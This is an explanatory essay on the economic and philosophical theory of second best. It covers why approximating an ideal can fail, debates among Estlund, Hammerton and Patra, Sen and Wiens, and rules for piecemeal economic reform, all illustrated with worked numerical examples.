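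Lipsey's tariff example implies that a country that cannot remove its tariff on tea should subsidise sugar. If the country also imports salt, which has no effect on how much tea people buy, there is no such reason to subsidise salt. Unlike the ideal, the second best treats the two goods differently, because only sugar affects the trade-off that the tariff has distorted.

Some summaries of the theory claim too much for separability. Hammerton and Patra write that the theorem does not apply if the value function and the constraint are both sums, with a separate term for each variable. The clinic looks like a poor test of this, since its value is a product, and an extra nurse is worth more when there are more medicines. But the logarithm turns a product into a sum:

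ln(xyz) = ln x + ln y + ln z.

Taking the logarithm changes the gaps between options but not their order, and finding the best option requires only the order. A clinic that maximises ln x + ln y + ln z therefore chooses the same budget as one that maximises xyz. The logarithmic objective and the constraint, x + y + z = 1, are both sums, yet under the landlord's contract the clinic should abandon equal spending on medicines and rooms, even though equal spending is still possible. Separability preserves the conditions among items outside the blocked pair, but not the conditions that link those items to the pair.

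The same point applies to Wiens's choice of e·f·s. Wiens explains in a note that the function is deliberately not a sum, because separability would let a society escape the theorem, but its logarithm is a sum. The theorem still applies to the corrected version of the example above, because with only three criteria there is no pair outside the block.

For a rule of thumb to hold as originally worded, the protection must also run in the other direction. Suppose that nurses and medicines can partly substitute for each other, so that value is (√x + √y)²·z. The ideal spends a quarter of the budget on nurses, a quarter on medicines and half on rooms. If medicines become unavailable, the best clinic spends half on nurses and half on rooms. The last pound should still be worth the same on nurses as on rooms, as it should after any cap on medicines. But the rule "spend twice as much on rooms as on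 nurses" no longer holds, because the right balance between nurses and rooms depended on the medicines. A manager who kept following it would lose a ninth of the value still available.

Economists regard full separability as rare in a whole economy. Wiens cites the welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who called it a special case given the thousands of products and inputs involved, and Blackorby and colleagues, who pointed to the many different consumers. Separability is more plausible for parts of an economy. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved a result of this kind about taxes. A government that must redistribute through an income tax discourages some work, so the balance between work and consumption departs from the ideal. Atkinson and Stiglitz showed that the government need not compensate by taxing some goods more than others if everyone has the same tastes in goods and those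 tastes do not depend on how much leisure people have. If people who work less have a stronger taste for skiing, a tax on skis might help.

To check whether the warning applies, the first step is to identify the balance that cannot be achieved. The next is to ask, for each remaining condition, whether the two things it links affect that balance. If they don't, the ideal's condition is still the right one for that pair, even though the rest of the ideal has failed. This is a narrower question than whether everything in an economy or a society is connected.

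### When one part makes another harmful

Many ideals, such as competition plus a pollution tax, are lists of things to have or do, with no amounts to vary. The marginal rates in the derivation do not help with such lists, so the corresponding question is whether the effect of adding one part depends on which other parts are in place.

The philosopher David Estlund uses medicines to show the difference, and Hammerton and Patra adapt the case. A doctor prescribes a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. A patient who can get only one should take it, since each works without the other. Another patient has a critical heart condition. Pill A suppresses it but has debilitating side effects, which pill B relieves. Without pill A, pill B is useless. If only pill A is available, the patient must weigh the heart condition against the side effects, and the doctor's prescription for both pills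 does not settle which is worse.

In *Utopophobia* (2019), Estlund identifies the assumption that would make partial compliance safe and calls it Superset. According to Superset, when a full set of conditions is valuable, adding some of the missing conditions to an incomplete version makes it better, even if the result is still incomplete. The mistake he calls the fallacy of approximation is to infer Superset from the value of the complete set. The pill example shows that this inference is invalid, because a patient who takes only pill B has more of the prescription than a patient who takes neither pill, but is no better off.

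The cement table is a harder test for Superset, which implies that competition without the tax and the tax without competition should each improve on the untaxed monopoly. Both are worse. Superset is right only in comparisons with the complete ideal, which is better than every other case by definition. It also cannot rank competition alone against the tax alone, because neither contains the other.

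Superset can be trusted when the parts of the ideal do not interact, so that each adds the same value whatever else is in place. Each part must add something when all the others are present, or the ideal would be just as good without it. It therefore adds the same amount when others are missing, so no reversal is possible and each part the patient or regulator can get is worth having.

Interaction does not always produce a reversal. A burglar alarm adds less to a house that already has a guard dog, but it still adds something. A reversal requires the effect to change sign, as the pollution tax's effect does when the cement industry is a monopoly instead of competitive. This is most likely when one part of an ideal is there to offset another, as pill B offsets pill A, or when two flaws have been offsetting each other, as monopoly and unpriced pollution do. The parts need not physically affect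 each other. For example, someone who wanted a grey suit but can only get blue trousers may prefer a blue jacket.

Hammerton and Patra accept that Superset is false but think it poorly describes how people reason by approximation. One objection is that people often approximate by avoiding something. Someone who wants a car that is cheap, safe and any colour but blue may prefer a red one to an indigo one, because indigo is nearly blue. The red car does not have all the indigo car's properties plus another, so Superset does not describe this reasoning. To cover such cases, Estlund's account needs some notion of resemblance, and how to measure resemblance is a separate question.

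Hammerton and Patra also object that Estlund turns every such argument into a deduction from a false premise. Most people who choose the available option nearest the ideal believe only that nearer is usually better in cases of that kind, not that it always is. Estlund could reply with narrower versions of Superset, each limited to a field where it holds, but Hammerton and Patra think this fails for two reasons. A single exception would make the narrower principle false, even where it was a good guide. And anyone who knew the principle to be true would normally know enough about the value of the options not to need to approximate.

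The first of these points is persuasive. A regulator has to act on what is probable, and a principle that holds in nine cases out of ten is useful even if it is not always true. The second point seems too strong. Wiens gives a case, also from Estlund, in which a doctor prescribes an ounce each of two liquid medicines that boost each other's effect. The doctor assures the patient that more of either is always better, up to an ounce. A patient who has only half an ounce of one medicine can then safely take it with a full ounce of the other, without knowing how much better a fuller dose is, or why.

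Wiens uses this case to show why approximation is so tempting, and argues that it can still fail in cases with an analogous structure. But the structure lacks something the theorem needs, because taking more of one medicine does not leave less of the other. Schwarz concludes that the proof requires the features to trade off against each other. When the clinic spends a pound too much on medicines, the harm comes from having a pound less for nurses and rooms. Where the features do not compete, and more of each is better at every level of the others, moving towards the ideal on any feature is an improvement.

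### Whether value changes gradually

Hammerton and Patra also object to Superset because many ideals are matters of degree. A saver who should put $1,000 into a retirement fund may put in $900 because it is close to $1,000. They think only a contrived description would make $900 a fuller version of some smaller sum. Listing "at least $100", "at least $200" and so on as separate conditions would bring the case under Superset, but it would obscure the question that matters, which is how the value changes between one amount and the next.

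In their example, a financial adviser says that an extra contribution is worth making only if the government matches it, and recommends contributing $1,000. But the saver has only $900. Under one possible policy, the government matches every dollar up to $1,000. Under another, it pays a flat $1,000 to anyone who contributes at least $1,000, and nothing to anyone else. Suppose a dollar locked away until retirement is worth 90 cents to the saver today.

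| Contribution | Net gain if the government matches every dollar | Net gain if it pays only at $1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 | $400 | −$50 |
| $900 | $720 | −$90 |
| $1,000 | $800 | $800 |

Under the first policy, contributing $900 brings in 90% of the gain from the ideal contribution and is the best the saver can do. Under the second, it is the worst choice in the table. Each step closer to $1,000 loses money until the last, which the saver can't afford, so the best affordable contribution is the one furthest from the ideal. The saver could also borrow the remaining $100, which would be worth doing even if the lender charged several hundred dollars for the loan.

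The theorem does not apply to the second policy, because the theorem's derivation requires smooth functions and this policy has a jump. The saver is still at risk, because a jump can make approximation fail even when there is only one feature and no other condition to consider.

Continuity guarantees that a sufficiently small gap from the ideal loses little value, but not that a given gap is small enough. Suppose the government paid nothing on the first $950 saved and then $20 for every further dollar, up to a limit of $1,000. Value would now be continuous, but a saver with $900, only $100 short, would still get nothing. Continuity also does not ensure that value rises all the way to the ideal. In Schwarz's example from the first section, the ideal amount is 7 and the best amount below 6 is 2, yet value can change as gradually as one likes between them.

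It therefore helps to know how value changes between the present position and the closest point to the ideal that people can reach. Some thresholds are written down, such as the minimum contribution in a pension scheme, the number of votes needed to pass a law or the income at which a family loses a benefit. Others have to be discovered, such as how many people must be immune before an infection stops spreading. If a threshold is out of reach, the money or effort spent approaching it may be better used elsewhere, but if it is just within reach, the last step may be worth more than all the earlier ones together.

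## Choosing what closeness to the ideal is measured in

Anyone who tries to get as close as possible to an ideal must first decide which features to compare and how much each difference counts. Philosophers often criticize approximation with two everyday examples, a glass of wine and a car. Approximation fails in both because it compares features that matter little to the person choosing.

### Wine and cars

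In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen points out that a person who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least of all. The mixture is closer to red wine in composition, but if the red has run out, this person would be better off with white.

Suppose the drinker would rate pure red at 10, pure white at 7 and an even mixture at 2. As white replaces red in the glass, the rating first falls and then rises, much as in Schwarz's example from the first section. So resemblance can mislead even when the options differ in a single feature. But resemblance in how enjoyable the glasses are doesn't mislead here, because white, at 7, is closer to red than the mixture is.

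In *The Bioethics of Second Best*, Goodin (2012) quotes a similar case from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. On Margalit's account, the Catholic Church regards being a nun as the ideal life for women, but one that most women cannot attain. The Church's second best is to become a mother, not a nun who is lax about celibacy. The lax nun's life looks more like the ideal, but it has neither the devotion of the convent nor the good of a family.

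Hammerton and Patra compare the wine case with two others. In the first, experts advise someone who wants to stop drinking to join Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid alcoholic friends and get rid of the whisky at home. The nearest meeting is too far away, so the person does the other two. In the second, someone wants a cold beer after work, finds only warm beer and drinks that. In all three cases people pick the option most like the ideal, yet Hammerton and Patra expect readers to find the first person's choice sensible, the warm beer doubtful and the mixed wine absurd. The reasoning has the same form each time, so the difference must come from the features in which each option resembles the ideal. Avoiding alcoholic friends helps a person stay sober even without the meetings, whereas adding a little red to white wine does not make it a better drink.

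An option can also be near the ideal under one description and far from it under another. Hammerton and Patra imagine an ideal salad of walnuts, Italian dressing, radicchio and ricotta. A cook could replace the radicchio with endive and the ricotta with cottage cheese, or just leave out the ricotta. The salad without cheese has three of the four ideal ingredients and the one with substitutes has only two, but the second tastes more like the ideal. Hammerton and Patra therefore describe the ideal by its taste. Räikkä's *The Problem of the Second Best* (2000) had already called the theorem itself "description-sensitive".

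In Goodin's example, a buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the only cars available are a new silver Toyota and a week-old black Jaguar. The Toyota shares two of the ideal's three features and the Jaguar shares none, but Goodin would probably rather have the Jaguar. Goodin attributes the mistaken choice of the Toyota to "suboptimization", meaning that the buyer attends to newness and colour but ignores luxury. Hammerton and Patra doubt that a buyer who cares about luxury would forget it. They think the mistake is claiming that the Toyota resembles the Rolls more, when it is further from the Rolls in luxury.

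The list of features doesn't show that gap. On the list, a week-old car counts as simply not new, and a Jaguar counts as no more like a Rolls than a Toyota does. The table instead gives each feature an invented score from 0 to 1.

| Car | Luxury | Newness | Colour | Total gap, all features equal | Total gap, luxury counted 10 times and newness 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silver Rolls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
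| Week-old black Jaguar | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.21 | 3.05 |
| New silver Toyota | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 7.00 |

Scoring by degrees alone does not put the Jaguar ahead, because colour still counts as much as luxury. The Jaguar comes ahead only when the buyer also weights each gap by how much the feature matters. Goodin's example is therefore a good argument against counting shared features, but there is a reasonable measure by which the Jaguar is closer to the Rolls than the Toyota is.

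Goodin adds that when there is only one criterion, the second best must be whatever is most like the first best on that criterion. This is right for criteria where more is always better, such as enjoyment. The wine example fits the claim because the drinker judges wine by enjoyment, even though the glasses differ only in their share of red.

### Judging societies by their distance from perfect justice

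For wine and cars, resemblance to an ideal is at best a shortcut to judging something else, but some rankings are based entirely on resemblance. Judges at a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest should prefer whoever differs least from Chaplin, and a judge who had never seen Chaplin could not rank the contestants. The philosopher Jacob Barrett uses the contest to explain the claim that a society is more just the less it deviates from perfect justice.

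Rawls's work suggests a similar view, since he held that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason. In *Deviating from the ideal* (2022), Barrett calls this the benchmark view. If this view is correct, philosophers must describe the perfectly just society before they can say much about how just any other society is.

Many comparisons do not work like the Chaplin contest. Sen (2008) observed that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain does not help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. But judging which of them is nearer to Everest does require knowing where Everest is. Whether justice is more like height or more like nearness to Everest depends on what makes societies just.

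The theory of second best gives a reason to doubt that a society becomes more just as it comes to resemble the ideal more closely. A society of perfect compliance would not need the office for victims of injustice from the first section. Closing that office in a real country would remove one deviation from the ideal but make the country less just.

Defenders of the benchmark can answer that their critics have described the ideal wrongly. Ben Laurence argued in 2021 that a perfectly just society is more like a body with an excellent immune system than one that never falls ill. It would have courts and compensation ready for when people did wrong, so a real country that closed its office would be moving away from it. This resolves the example, but it is odd to call such a society perfect when one in which nobody wrongs anybody seems more just than one that compensates its victims promptly.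 The lower standard would make more sense for a goal people hope to reach.

Changing the ideal also deals with only one example at a time. In the cement region from the first section, the ideal is already described correctly. Competition together with a tax of 30 a unit is the best arrangement, but either one alone lowers welfare.

A more general answer is to keep the ideal but measure distance from it along a different dimension. For the victims' office, that might be how much oppression people suffer. The perfect society has none, and a real country has less with the office than without it, so keeping the office leaves the country closer to the ideal, which is the right result. The same change of measure works for cement.

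| Arrangement | Ideal conditions unmet | Units of output away from the ideal | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with the tax (ideal) | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly without the tax | 2 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 1 | 25 | 937.5 |
| Competition without the tax | 1 | 30 | 800 |

If we count unmet conditions, the untaxed monopoly is furthest from the ideal, even though only the ideal gives higher welfare. Measuring distance in output ranks all four cases correctly, because welfare in this example depends only on how far output is from 50 units.

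If we define a society's deviation from the ideal as how much less just it is, we always get the right ranking, but we don't explain why one society is more just than another. A useful measure has to track whatever makes the ideal society ideal, such as freedom or the absence of oppression. But then the ideal itself begins to look unnecessary, which is Barrett's own objection to the benchmark view. If we can tell which of two societies has less oppression, we can say directly that it is better in that respect. It is also closer to a society with no oppression, but this gives no further reason to prefer it.

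The way philosophers choose an ideal raises the same difficulty. Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, describes them as comparing imagined societies by a standard that specifies how much liberty, well-being and other basic goods matter. They need this standard before they choose an ideal, or they would be arguing in a circle, claiming for example that Rawls's principles are ideal because a society governed by them best realises Rawls's principles. But they can apply the same standard to real societies too. Wiens adds that the ideal society's balance of these goods may be wrong for a real one. Where inequality is vast, for instance, a government may be justified in restricting freedoms that it should leave alone in a more equal society.

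It is harder to compare options without knowing the ideal when the best amount of something lies in the middle of a scale. In the cement region, someone who looks only at output needs to know that 50 units is best to say whether 40 is better than 80. But 50 is best only because it gives the largest surplus of worth over cost, and a larger surplus is always better. Among the principles philosophers have proposed for comparing societies, Barrett finds none that puts the best amount in the middle of a scale.

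Proportionate punishment may be an exception. Someone who believes that a crime deserves five years in prison will think both two years and ten unjust, and needs the five-year figure to judge how unjust each is. But that principle concerns a single prison sentence, and it is not obvious how to extend it to a whole society.

### Closeness in basic goods

Schwarz thinks there may still be a good sense in which the best achievable state is always the closest to the ideal. The argument applies to basic goods, which people value for their own sake, and it assumes that they are separable, so that total value is a sum with one term for each good:

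V = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

It also assumes that more of each good is always better. Suppose the ideal has every good at its highest level, but people cannot have them all in full. Because value is a sum, a state's total shortfall from the ideal is the sum of its shortfalls in each good. None of these can be negative, since no state has more of any good than the ideal. The state with the smallest total shortfall is then both the closest to the ideal and the most valuable.

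A state nearer the ideal is better if each gap is measured by the value lost, but not always if it is measured by amounts. Take V = 10x + y, where each good runs from 0 to 1. The ideal is (1, 1), which is worth 11. The state (0.5, 1) is 0.5 away from the ideal. The state (0.9, 0.5) is 0.6 away if the two gaps are added, or 0.51 away in a straight line. So (0.5, 1) is nearer by either measure, but it is worth 6 and the other state is worth 9.5.

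Multiplying the gaps in x by 10 corrects the error. The distances become 5 for the state worth 6 and 1.5 for the state worth 9.5. These are the amounts by which the two states fall short of 11, so the corrected distance is just the value function written another way.

People with the right weights can still combine the gaps in the wrong way. Suppose one state loses 3 units of value on each of two goods, while another loses 5 on one good and nothing on the other. The second state is better because it loses 5 in total rather than 6, but its straight-line distance from the ideal is greater, at 5 against about 4.2. Sen saw the general problem in Rawls's theory. Societies can violate different liberties, to different degrees, or distribute income and other resources unfairly, and a description of the perfectly just society does not show how to weigh these departures against one another.

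Schwarz's argument also works only if no state exceeds the ideal in any good. Many ideals don't meet this condition, because they are the best compromise within some limit. In the corrected example from the last section, value is freedom × equality × security and the ideal has all three at 0.5. If equality is limited to 0.3, the society nearest to the ideal keeps freedom and security at 0.5 and has 60% of the ideal's value. The best society possible under that limit has more freedom and security, and 80.2% of the ideal's value.

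This example meets Schwarz's other conditions, since the logarithm turns the product into a sum and more of each good is always better. Closeness fails because it treats extra freedom, like missing freedom, as a departure from the ideal. Counting only the shortfalls would not help much either, because both societies fall short only in equality, and by the same amount, so they would tie.

Someone who knows enough to measure closeness to the ideal correctly therefore has little need to measure it. According to Hammerton and Patra, Räikkä concluded in 2014 that it is usually uncharitable to interpret people as reasoning by approximation, since anyone entitled to reason that way could rank the options without doing so.

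Sen draws a broader conclusion, that identifying the ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing among the options people actually have. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect painting does not help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí, and campaigners against slavery did not need to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) accepts this for blatant injustices but not for complex comparisons, such as between two types of welfare state.

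Complex comparisons are often hard because people do not know the weights, but sometimes they can work these out from an ideal. Suppose an experienced doctor cannot write down a value function for the clinic from the earlier sections but is sure that the ideal budget is 50% for nurses, 30% for medicines and 20% for rooms. If value is a product of powers of the amounts spent on each, xᵃyᵇzᶜ, the ideal share of each item is proportional to its power, so the powers must be in the ratio 5:3:2. If the landlord then insists that the clinic spend twice as much on rooms as on nurses, the manager can calculate that the best budget is 23.3% for nurses, 30% for medicines and 46.7% for rooms.

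Here the ideal helps the manager work out the value function, although the resulting budget does not look much like the ideal. The manager also has to know that the function is a product of powers. Some ideals don't help in this way. For V = 10x + y, the ideal is (1, 1), but it would be the same for any positive weights. Wiens accepts that ideals can have this modest role, since any standard for judging real societies should still rank the ideal above the other imagined societies that the theorist compared with it.

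### Resemblance when the value function is unknown

Hammerton and Patra agree that approximation is unnecessary for someone who knows the value function. A dealer in plain gold pieces, whose price depends only on their weight, can weigh them. Few rankings are that simple. Someone might have to rank four paintings by price: a large late Van Gogh, a smaller late one, a medium-sized early one, and a Vermeer. They may know that artist, period and size all matter without knowing how they combine.

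For such cases, Hammerton and Patra propose *relevant descriptive similarity*, which is resemblance in the features that a person has reason to think affect value.

1. List the features relevant to the value in question.
2. Compare the options on those features. One option is more similar to another than to some third option if the two of them have everything the third has, to at least the same degree, and also have something that it lacks or has less of.
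3. Rank the options, relying on the belief that each feature adds value by itself. If the best option is already known, rank the others by their similarity to it.
4. Infer that the ranking by similarity is probably also the ranking by value.

Their main example is democracy. They take the relevant features to be regular elections, freedom to protest and the degree of press freedom, and compare five societies.

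| Society | Regular elections | Freedom to protest | Press freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | High |
| B | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| C | Yes | Yes | Low |
| D | No | Yes | Medium |
| E | Yes | No | Medium |

Hammerton and Patra rank A above B and B above C, and hold that no other ranking follows without beliefs about how much each feature counts. But their rules also seem to imply that B ranks above D and E, since each of those lacks something B has and has nothing B lacks. The rules don't determine how C, D and E rank against one another. Comparing C with D, for example, means deciding how much press freedom would make up for having no elections.

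Step 2 does not always capture resemblance. Suppose A's press were almost completely free, while the presses of B and C were both heavily censored, C's slightly more so. B would then be much more like C than like A, as Hammerton and Patra agree in their informal discussion of the example. Under the formal rule, B still counts as more similar to A, because A and B both have more press freedom than C. The rule identifies which societies have at least as much of everything. It is useful because it requires no weights, but it is weaker than the word "similarity" suggests and leaves many pairs unranked.

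The inference in step 4 is stronger the more likely the ranking by similarity is to match the ranking by value. Hammerton and Patra call this probability α. For plain gold pieces compared by weight, α is 1. For gold jewellery it is lower, because fine workmanship can make a light piece more valuable than a heavy one, but it is still fairly high. For a newly minted coin, an 1837 sovereign, an intricate necklace and a bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night of her fatal crash, α is very low, because weight has little to do with their prices.

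Breaking the reasoning into steps makes mistakes easier to find. The person who buys the Toyota goes wrong at step 2, by assuming it is closer to the Rolls without checking how luxurious it is. Someone who expects each newly competitive market to make an economy more efficient goes wrong at step 3, because competition in one market may not help while other markets remain distorted.

Knowing the best option does not remove this risk. If a doctor prescribes two pills without explaining them, the patient can reasonably infer that taking both is best. To infer that one pill is better than none, the patient must also believe that only the number of pills matters. That belief is false for pills A and B from the last section, because B only relieves the side effects of A.

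Hammerton and Patra answer the charge of redundancy well by describing people who can name the relevant features but cannot weight them. They are less helpful about α, which is easy to estimate for gold because anyone can check prices. There are no prices to check for the justice of societies, and someone who does not know the value function will often not know how reliable similarity is either. The probability then depends on how strong the evidence is that each feature still helps when others are missing.

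### Aiming at an ideal

People use an ideal as a destination as well as a standard for ranking arrangements. Just as the route to the highest peak may go downhill in places, a society might be right to accept a less just arrangement for a time on its way to a perfectly just one. In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens concluded that the theorem is less damaging to this use than critics had supposed.

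One criticism is that values conflict. Goodin argued in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995) that societies can rarely realise all their ideals at once, and that what is desirable in the best case may be a poor guide to the choices that remain. Wiens replies on behalf of ideal theorists that they already allow for this, because principles such as Rawls's specify how to balance conflicting values. Another criticism is that ideal institutions may work badly in real conditions. The reply is that reformers need not copy those institutions and can look for the feasible ones that best satisfy the ideal's principles. Closeness to the ideal is then measured by how well institutions satisfy its principles, not by how much they resemble the ideal institutions.

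A more serious criticism is that real societies never meet all the background assumptions of an ideal theory. Wiens answers that the theorem applies only when one of the ideal's principles is unmet, and a false assumption does not guarantee that. To use the theorem against an ideal as a final goal, critics would have to show that at least one of its principles will stay unmet. Wiens thinks nobody has shown this for ideals in general. It would be very hard to show it convincingly without trying to realise a wide range of ideals and failing.

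According to the theorem, if one principle is going to stay unmet, the state that satisfies as many of the others as possible need not be the best one available. This undermines a common fallback of some ideal theorists, who concede that a society may never reach the ideal but say it should get as close as it can. Wiens sees two ways to defend the ideal as a goal despite this, and both require more than a description of the ideal.

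One is to produce credible evidence that a society can reach the ideal. This involves finding out what causes the present injustices and whether any available reform would remove them. Wiens does not specify how likely success has to be, but one can calculate it for the cement region. Suppose the regulator introduces the tax and then tries to bring in competition. If competition follows, welfare ends up 50 higher than under the untaxed monopoly, and if it never does, welfare stays 262.5 lower. Ignoring the time between the reforms, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of completing it is above 84%. Starting with competition risks a loss of 400 and requires a chance of about 89%. These thresholds are high because the region already has 96% of the ideal's welfare and so has little to gain.

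The other defence is to show that trying to approach the ideal would probably lead to the best state a society can achieve. This requires a theorist to estimate where the attempt would lead and compare the result with the alternatives. Wiens points out that this comparison already identifies the state worth pursuing, so that state's resemblance to the ideal gives no additional reason to pursue it.

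In 2022 Wiens extended this into a general argument, in reply to the philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller. If a society can satisfy the ideal's principles, they are the right long-term goal only if the best feasible society satisfies them. It may not, because the theorist compared only societies that fit certain favourable assumptions, and a better feasible society may not fit them. If the society cannot satisfy the principles, the most similar feasible set of principles is the right goal only if the best feasible society satisfies that set. Either way, someone has to identify the best feasible society, and after that the ideal doesn't help to choose the goal.

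Often nobody can identify it, and Wiens concludes that in such cases nobody can establish that the ideal, or the nearest feasible thing to it, is the right goal. That standard is too high for most decisions. On Hammerton and Patra's account, someone with good reason to think that options closer to the ideal are usually better in a given field could treat the nearest set of principles as the best bet without proof. But Wiens is right that resemblance to the ideal is not itself such a reason.

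Wiens also distinguishes the principles a society should end up satisfying from those it should try to satisfy. Because of how people are motivated, aiming at an unreachable ideal could be the most effective way to reach the best feasible arrangement. An ideal theorist who believes this has to compare the likely results of aiming at the ideal with those of aiming at something else.

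## Choosing a reform when the second best cannot be calculated

Nobody can calculate the second best for a whole economy. The calculation would need a model of every tax, mark-up, missing market and gap in people's information, and no such model exists. Lipsey adds that firms developing new products do not know which will succeed, so even the ideal division of resources is undefined until the results are known. Governments still have to make decisions such as whether to cut a tariff or whether to build a bridge.

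### Judging each reform in its own setting

Lipsey advises choosing a narrower goal than the welfare of the whole society, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the least cost. Economists can then check their predictions against what happens. For years, Ontario's public power company charged customers the average cost of electricity from its cheap hydroelectric plants and its more expensive coal and nuclear plants. Whenever demand at that price exceeded supply, it built another plant, even though customers would not have paid what the new electricity cost. An adviser could spot this waste without a model of the Canadian economy.

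In 1971, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a simple way to include side effects. A small policy change affects total welfare only through markets where price differs from full cost and the policy changes how much people buy. For each such market, one multiplies the gap by the change in quantity, then adds up the results.

Suppose a city cuts its bus fare slightly, to £1, when each ride costs £2 to provide. Passengers take 1,000 more rides a day, each worth about £1 to them, so the extra rides waste about £1,000. Drivers make 400 fewer car trips, each of which had cost other drivers £4 in delays, so those drivers save £1,600. The net gain is about £600 a day. If the city already charged drivers for the delays they cause, the same cut would be a mistake.

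Harberger thought that few markets would both have a gap and respond to a typical policy. Lipsey thinks that nearly every market has a gap, and that only evidence from each case can show how many respond. An adviser who forgot the car trips would have rejected the fare cut. Lipsey still accepts that cost-benefit analysis has used this kind of reasoning successfully, by correcting market prices for known distortions before adding up a project's costs and benefits.

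Lipsey thinks markets coordinate production better than any known alternative, so anyone proposing to restrict competition should have a good argument. That presumption is enough to rule out the massive tariffs that many developing countries once had, but it doesn't justify telling a poor country to end its sugar subsidies when subsidised American sugar would then wipe out its sugar industry and leave its workers unemployed.

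### When nobody knows which way to move

Sometimes an adviser has no idea whether a tax should be higher or lower. Ng called this "informational poverty" and argued in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, first published in 1977, that governments in this position should follow the rules of the ideal. Ng did not dispute Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, but argued that calculating and administering second-best rules is costly and often impossible.

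Suppose a finance minister is setting a tax on salt. In an ideal economy the tax would be zero, but distortions elsewhere make the best policy either a 5% tax or a 5% subsidy, and the minister thinks each is equally likely. If the harm equals the square of the error in percentage points, a zero tax does 25 units of harm in either case. A 3% tax does 4 units if the best policy is the tax and 64 if it is the subsidy, an average of 34, so the minister should choose zero.

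Lipsey replies in *Generality versus Context Specificity* that no real minister starts from zero in an otherwise ideal economy. If salt already carries an 8% tax and the minister cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, the same arithmetic favours leaving it at 8%. On this view, Ng's argument supports whatever policy is already in force. Lipsey and Ng agree in *Concluding Comments to the Debate* that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey holds that the third-best rule applies only where the first-best rule is already in place. Ng maintains in *Theory of Third Best* that, with correct use, piecemeal policies can still be useful.

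How to settle their disagreement depends on what the minister believes. If the harm from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, the tax with the least expected harm is the average of the values the minister thinks the best tax could have, weighted by their probabilities. If a rival industry got the 8% tax by lobbying, its level is no evidence about the best tax, and the average may be close to zero. If officials set it at 8% because salt works pollute a river, the average is probably closer to 8%. Not knowing the second best therefore doesn't by itself favour either the ideal's rule or the present policy.

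Lipsey also disputes the assumption that harm grows faster and faster as the error gets larger. No tax on peanuts, however high, could reduce a country's welfare to zero. Once the tax has stopped people buying peanuts, raising it further does no more harm, so the growth in harm must slow at some point. In Lipsey's numerical example, however, the slowing begins only when the tax passes about 100%, and he concedes that such a high rate has little practical importance.

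The example is more useful as a warning against removing a tax completely. It has three goods that consumers value equally, one of which carries a fixed 10% tax. The best tax on the second good is 4.8%, and abolishing that tax helps only if it exceeds 9.8%. If it is 8%, roughly halving it would help, but abolishing it would be worse than leaving it alone.

### Rules for partial reform

Economists have looked for safer rules than removing one distortion at a time. Lipsey reviews several and finds that each depends on conditions a government may be unable to check.

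| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Cut the largest distortion first | People can use the affected good in place of the undistorted ones |
| Cut the highest tax and raise the lowest | Both goods can replace the others, tax receipts rise in both markets, and there are no other kinds of distortion |
| Introduce a small policy that works against a distortion | The market that bears the policy's side effects has no distortion of its own |
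| Shrink every distortion in the same proportion | The reform reaches every distortion, including those with no common unit of measurement |

The first rule makes sense when every good can replace every other, because the best rate for one tax then lies between the highest and lowest of the rest. A tax above all the others must be too high. But the rule fails for an import that people use together with an untaxed good. That import should carry the higher tariff, as in the tariff example from the second section.

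A small policy is safe under the third rule because a new distortion causes almost no loss while it is small. The first buyers a new tax deters were barely willing to pay the pre-tax price. Where a tax or mark-up already exists, the buyers deterred by an increase value the good well above its cost, so even a small increase causes a real loss.

Lipsey also rejects the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one, but on weaker grounds. Lipsey states that in a country with two imports and one home-made good, all equally valued, a 50% tariff on both imports is worse than a 100% tariff on one and none on the other. Under Lipsey's own formula, however, the two small tariffs leave the country with 98.1% of its free-trade welfare, and the single large one leaves it with 95.2%. If the single tariff is kept at twice the rate of the two equal ones, the rule fails in this example only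 when the equal tariffs exceed about 800%.

Reducing all distortions together can prevent the welfare losses that single reforms can cause. In the cement region, replacing the monopolist with two rival firms while charging half the ideal tax would raise welfare from 1,200 to about 1,228, although completing either reform alone would lower it. Lipsey objects that nobody can measure equal reductions in a tax, a monopoly's mark-up and a gap in consumers' information. A government that has measured its main distortions can still reform them together, but it cannot be sure that the ones it left out are harmless.

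### Keeping production efficient

Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, mentioned in the second section, justifies keeping one part of the ideal, efficient production, even when taxes distort what households buy and how much they work. Suppose an economy's firms could make more of every good from the same labour and materials. Because the government can adjust the tax on each good separately, it could cut the tax on something everyone buys without changing the price firms receive. Households would pay less, and firms could use their spare capacity to meet the extra demand. Everyone would gain, so the wasteful arrangement was not the second best.

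This means that a government should generally tax what households buy but not what firms buy from one another. It also gives planners a way to judge projects. Suppose steel costs $100 a ton on the world market and a 50% tariff raises the domestic price to $150. A proposed state plant that uses $120 of imported materials per ton looks profitable at domestic prices, but the country would spend $120 abroad to avoid spending $100. Ian Little and Mirrlees recommended in 1968 that small countries value traded goods at world prices. At those prices the plant would lose money, so planners would reject it.

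The government must set a separate tax on each good and also deal with the effect on profits, because closing a wasteful firm reduces its owners' incomes. Hammond relaxed several original assumptions, allowing for goods that people can only buy whole and for some prices that vary with the quantity bought. In Hammond's version, a government can combine any reform that makes firms and the public sector more efficient with a change in household taxes, so that together they leave everyone better off. A government without those tax powers cannot rely on this result. A poor country that can collect revenue only at its ports, for example, may have to tax imported machinery.

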